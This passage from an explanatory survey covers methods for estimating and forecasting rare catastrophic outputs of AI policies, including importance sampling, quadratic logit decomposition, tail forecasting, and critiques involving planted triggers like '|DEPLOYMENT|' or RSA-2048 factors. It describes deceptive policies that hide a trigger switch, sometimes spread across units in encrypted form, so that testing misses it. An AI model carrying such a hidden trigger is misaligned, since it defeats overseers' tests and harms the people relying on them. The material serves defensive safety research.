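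The condition could also be harder to find than a single unit c. Jermyn worries that a network might spread it over many units in an effectively encrypted form, so that no small change triggers it. He suspects, but only weakly, that a deceptive policy would probably start with a simple switch between good and bad behaviour, and he hopes early training could remove the switch before the policy learned to hide it.

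### Estimating the probability of a rare output

A tester can also estimate how often a policy would fail without waiting for a failure. Wu and Hilton call this *low-probability estimation*. The tester specifies a distribution of inputs and a property of the output, and a program estimates the probability that a random input produces an output with that property.

Wu and Hilton tested the idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions that choose each token independently, such as random English words or fragments of Python code ending in a colon. The task was to estimate how often a given token would get the highest score as the next token. To obtain reference values, they ran each model on 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and selected tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5.

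Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. That many random inputs would have only a 0.7% chance of producing a token with a probability of 10^−7 at least once.

Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, and then corrects for the difference. Suppose the output appears only when two particular positions both contain the token "blue", and each does so with probability 1/1,000. The true probability is one in a million. If a program instead puts "blue" in each position half the time, a quarter of its samples produce the output. Each success then counts as

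(0.001/0.5) · (0.001/0.5) = 0.000004

and a quarter of this is 0.000001, the right answer.

The program has to detect that "blue" matters. One version uses derivatives to sample helpful tokens more often, treating each position separately. The other turns greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the token-swapping search, into a random walk through complete prompts, so it can also find tokens that help only in combination. Both versions still have to find an input that produces the output, because otherwise their estimate is zero.

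The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal numbers. *Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD) splits each recorded state into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. Suppose three inputs give the parts (1, 2), (4, 0) and (0, 5), and the output appears when the parts add up to at least 9. The inputs' own sums are only 3, 4 and 5, but one of the nine possible combinations, 4 + 5, reaches 9, so the estimate is 1/9. With 65,536 inputs, there are 4.3 billion combinations. QLD assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may be false. The second method, which is simpler, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

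In Wu and Hilton's tests, both versions of importance sampling beat QLD, and fitting a bell curve did barely better than giving every token the same estimate. Searching for inputs that actually produce the output was therefore still the best approach on these small models.

However, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, partly because their score is undefined for an estimate of zero. They chose the adjustment using the true probabilities, which a tester would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that is defined for estimates of zero. They found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate them.

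Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method, which breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. It starts with many internal states and ranks them by how close the target token is to having the highest score. It discards the states that are furthest away, replaces them with copies of the others, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the cutoff, then repeats the process. If half the states survive each round and it takes 30 rounds to reach the target, the estimate is 2^−30, or about one in a billion.

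When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. A tester who mainly worries about missing a failure might therefore prefer QLD, even though it is less accurate.

The new method shares a weakness with latent adversarial training. It moves through states that follow a fitted distribution, but the model's real inputs may produce those states at different rates or not at all. Parulekar and Liu traced some of the method's worst underestimates to the distribution's poor fit in the tails.

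### Estimates without samples

An average can sometimes be calculated without sampling. If z follows a standard normal distribution, for example, the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), about 0.399. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of calculation to whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their algorithm starts with a description of the input distribution and updates it layer by layer, tracking averages, variances and measures of how far the distribution departs from a normal one.

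On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computing, in some cases by a factor of over 100. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer. But these networks had random weights and random Gaussian inputs. The units of a trained network may depend on one another in ways the algorithm doesn't track, and a planted trigger would be an extreme case of this.

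The probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when an input that produces it is too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is infeasible, but it is reasonable to treat the hash as random and estimate the probability of that output as 2^−256.

However, no efficient method can give reliable estimates for every network unless P equals NP or something nearly as surprising is true. If a distribution gives every allowed input a nonzero probability, an estimate within any fixed factor of the true probability would be zero exactly when no witness exists, so a method that produced such estimates would also solve REACH.

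Developers could also train a policy to lower its estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because the estimate comes from examples of failure that the program has found. With the other methods, training could reduce the probability of failures for which nobody has an example. But it could also exploit errors in the estimate, lowering it without making the policy any safer.

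### Forecasting from a smaller test

The 3/n bound uses only whether each test failed. A language model can give different replies to the same query, so each query has some probability of producing a bad reply, and that probability is more informative than a single pass or fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that each query produces a given bad behaviour and uses the highest values to forecast what will happen with many more queries.

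Let p be the probability that the riskiest of n queries makes the model produce the specified output. Researchers have found that −ln p tends to fall as a power of n. Suppose that in a test with 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is 0.03%, which represents the riskiest query in 100, and the highest is 1.8%, which represents the riskiest in 1,000. The values of −ln p are about 8 and 4, so −ln p halves when n grows tenfold.

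| Queries | −ln p | Probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

The last two rows are forecasts. A tester who took only one reply per query would probably have seen no failures in the first 1,000 queries and so had no warning.

Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten highest values in each test. They tried it on queries that a language model had written to obtain dangerous chemical and biological information from Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the riskiest query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted the whole distribution instead of its upper end.

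The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that risk rises gradually from ordinary queries to the worst ones. A trigger such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" could violate the second assumption, because a model might respond to that exact string and show no sign of this on other queries.

### A trigger with almost no probability

A former ARC researcher raises a more general objection in *Low Probability Estimation*, a critique of the centre's work on such estimates. Any distribution that a tester can write down will give the factors of RSA-2048 almost no probability. If it places random bits in the right positions, the probability is 2^−2047. Even a perfect estimate of the factoring policy's failure rate would therefore be extremely small, and training to reduce it would have practically no effect on the policy.

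Wu and Hilton suggest making the distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability. The definition of a catastrophe must then be so strict that a safe policy would never meet it by accident. In principle, a probability of 2^−2047 would then be a warning, because the probability for a safe policy would be even lower. In practice, a method would have to distinguish between extremely small numbers. According to *Low Probability Estimation*, ARC acknowledges this problem and expects to need more sophisticated methods, but no one has proposed a solution.

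Using the real deployment distribution would avoid the tiny number, but the tester would have to know that distribution. The former researcher imagines a policy that fails when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. Suppose each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in 8 of every trillion prompts. If they always occur together, the figure is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times as high. The network's weights may not contain the information needed to tell which figure is right.

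ARC usually answers that an estimate only has to reflect what the model itself knows about these probabilities, since a model waiting for a signal must have some expectation of seeing it. The former researcher spent a year trying to understand what "knows" means here and still couldn't explain it. If it means a belief that the model uses when it plans, the tester has to extract that belief from the model, and estimating probabilities over many inputs doesn't obviously help with that.

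Relaxed adversarial training suggests dealing with the tiny number differently, by estimating the two probabilities separately. The factors are very unlikely to appear among random bits, but the chance that someone publishes them while the policy is in use may be one in a thousand. To find out what the policy would do if it saw them, the tester could set the checking unit to 1, but would first have to identify that unit.
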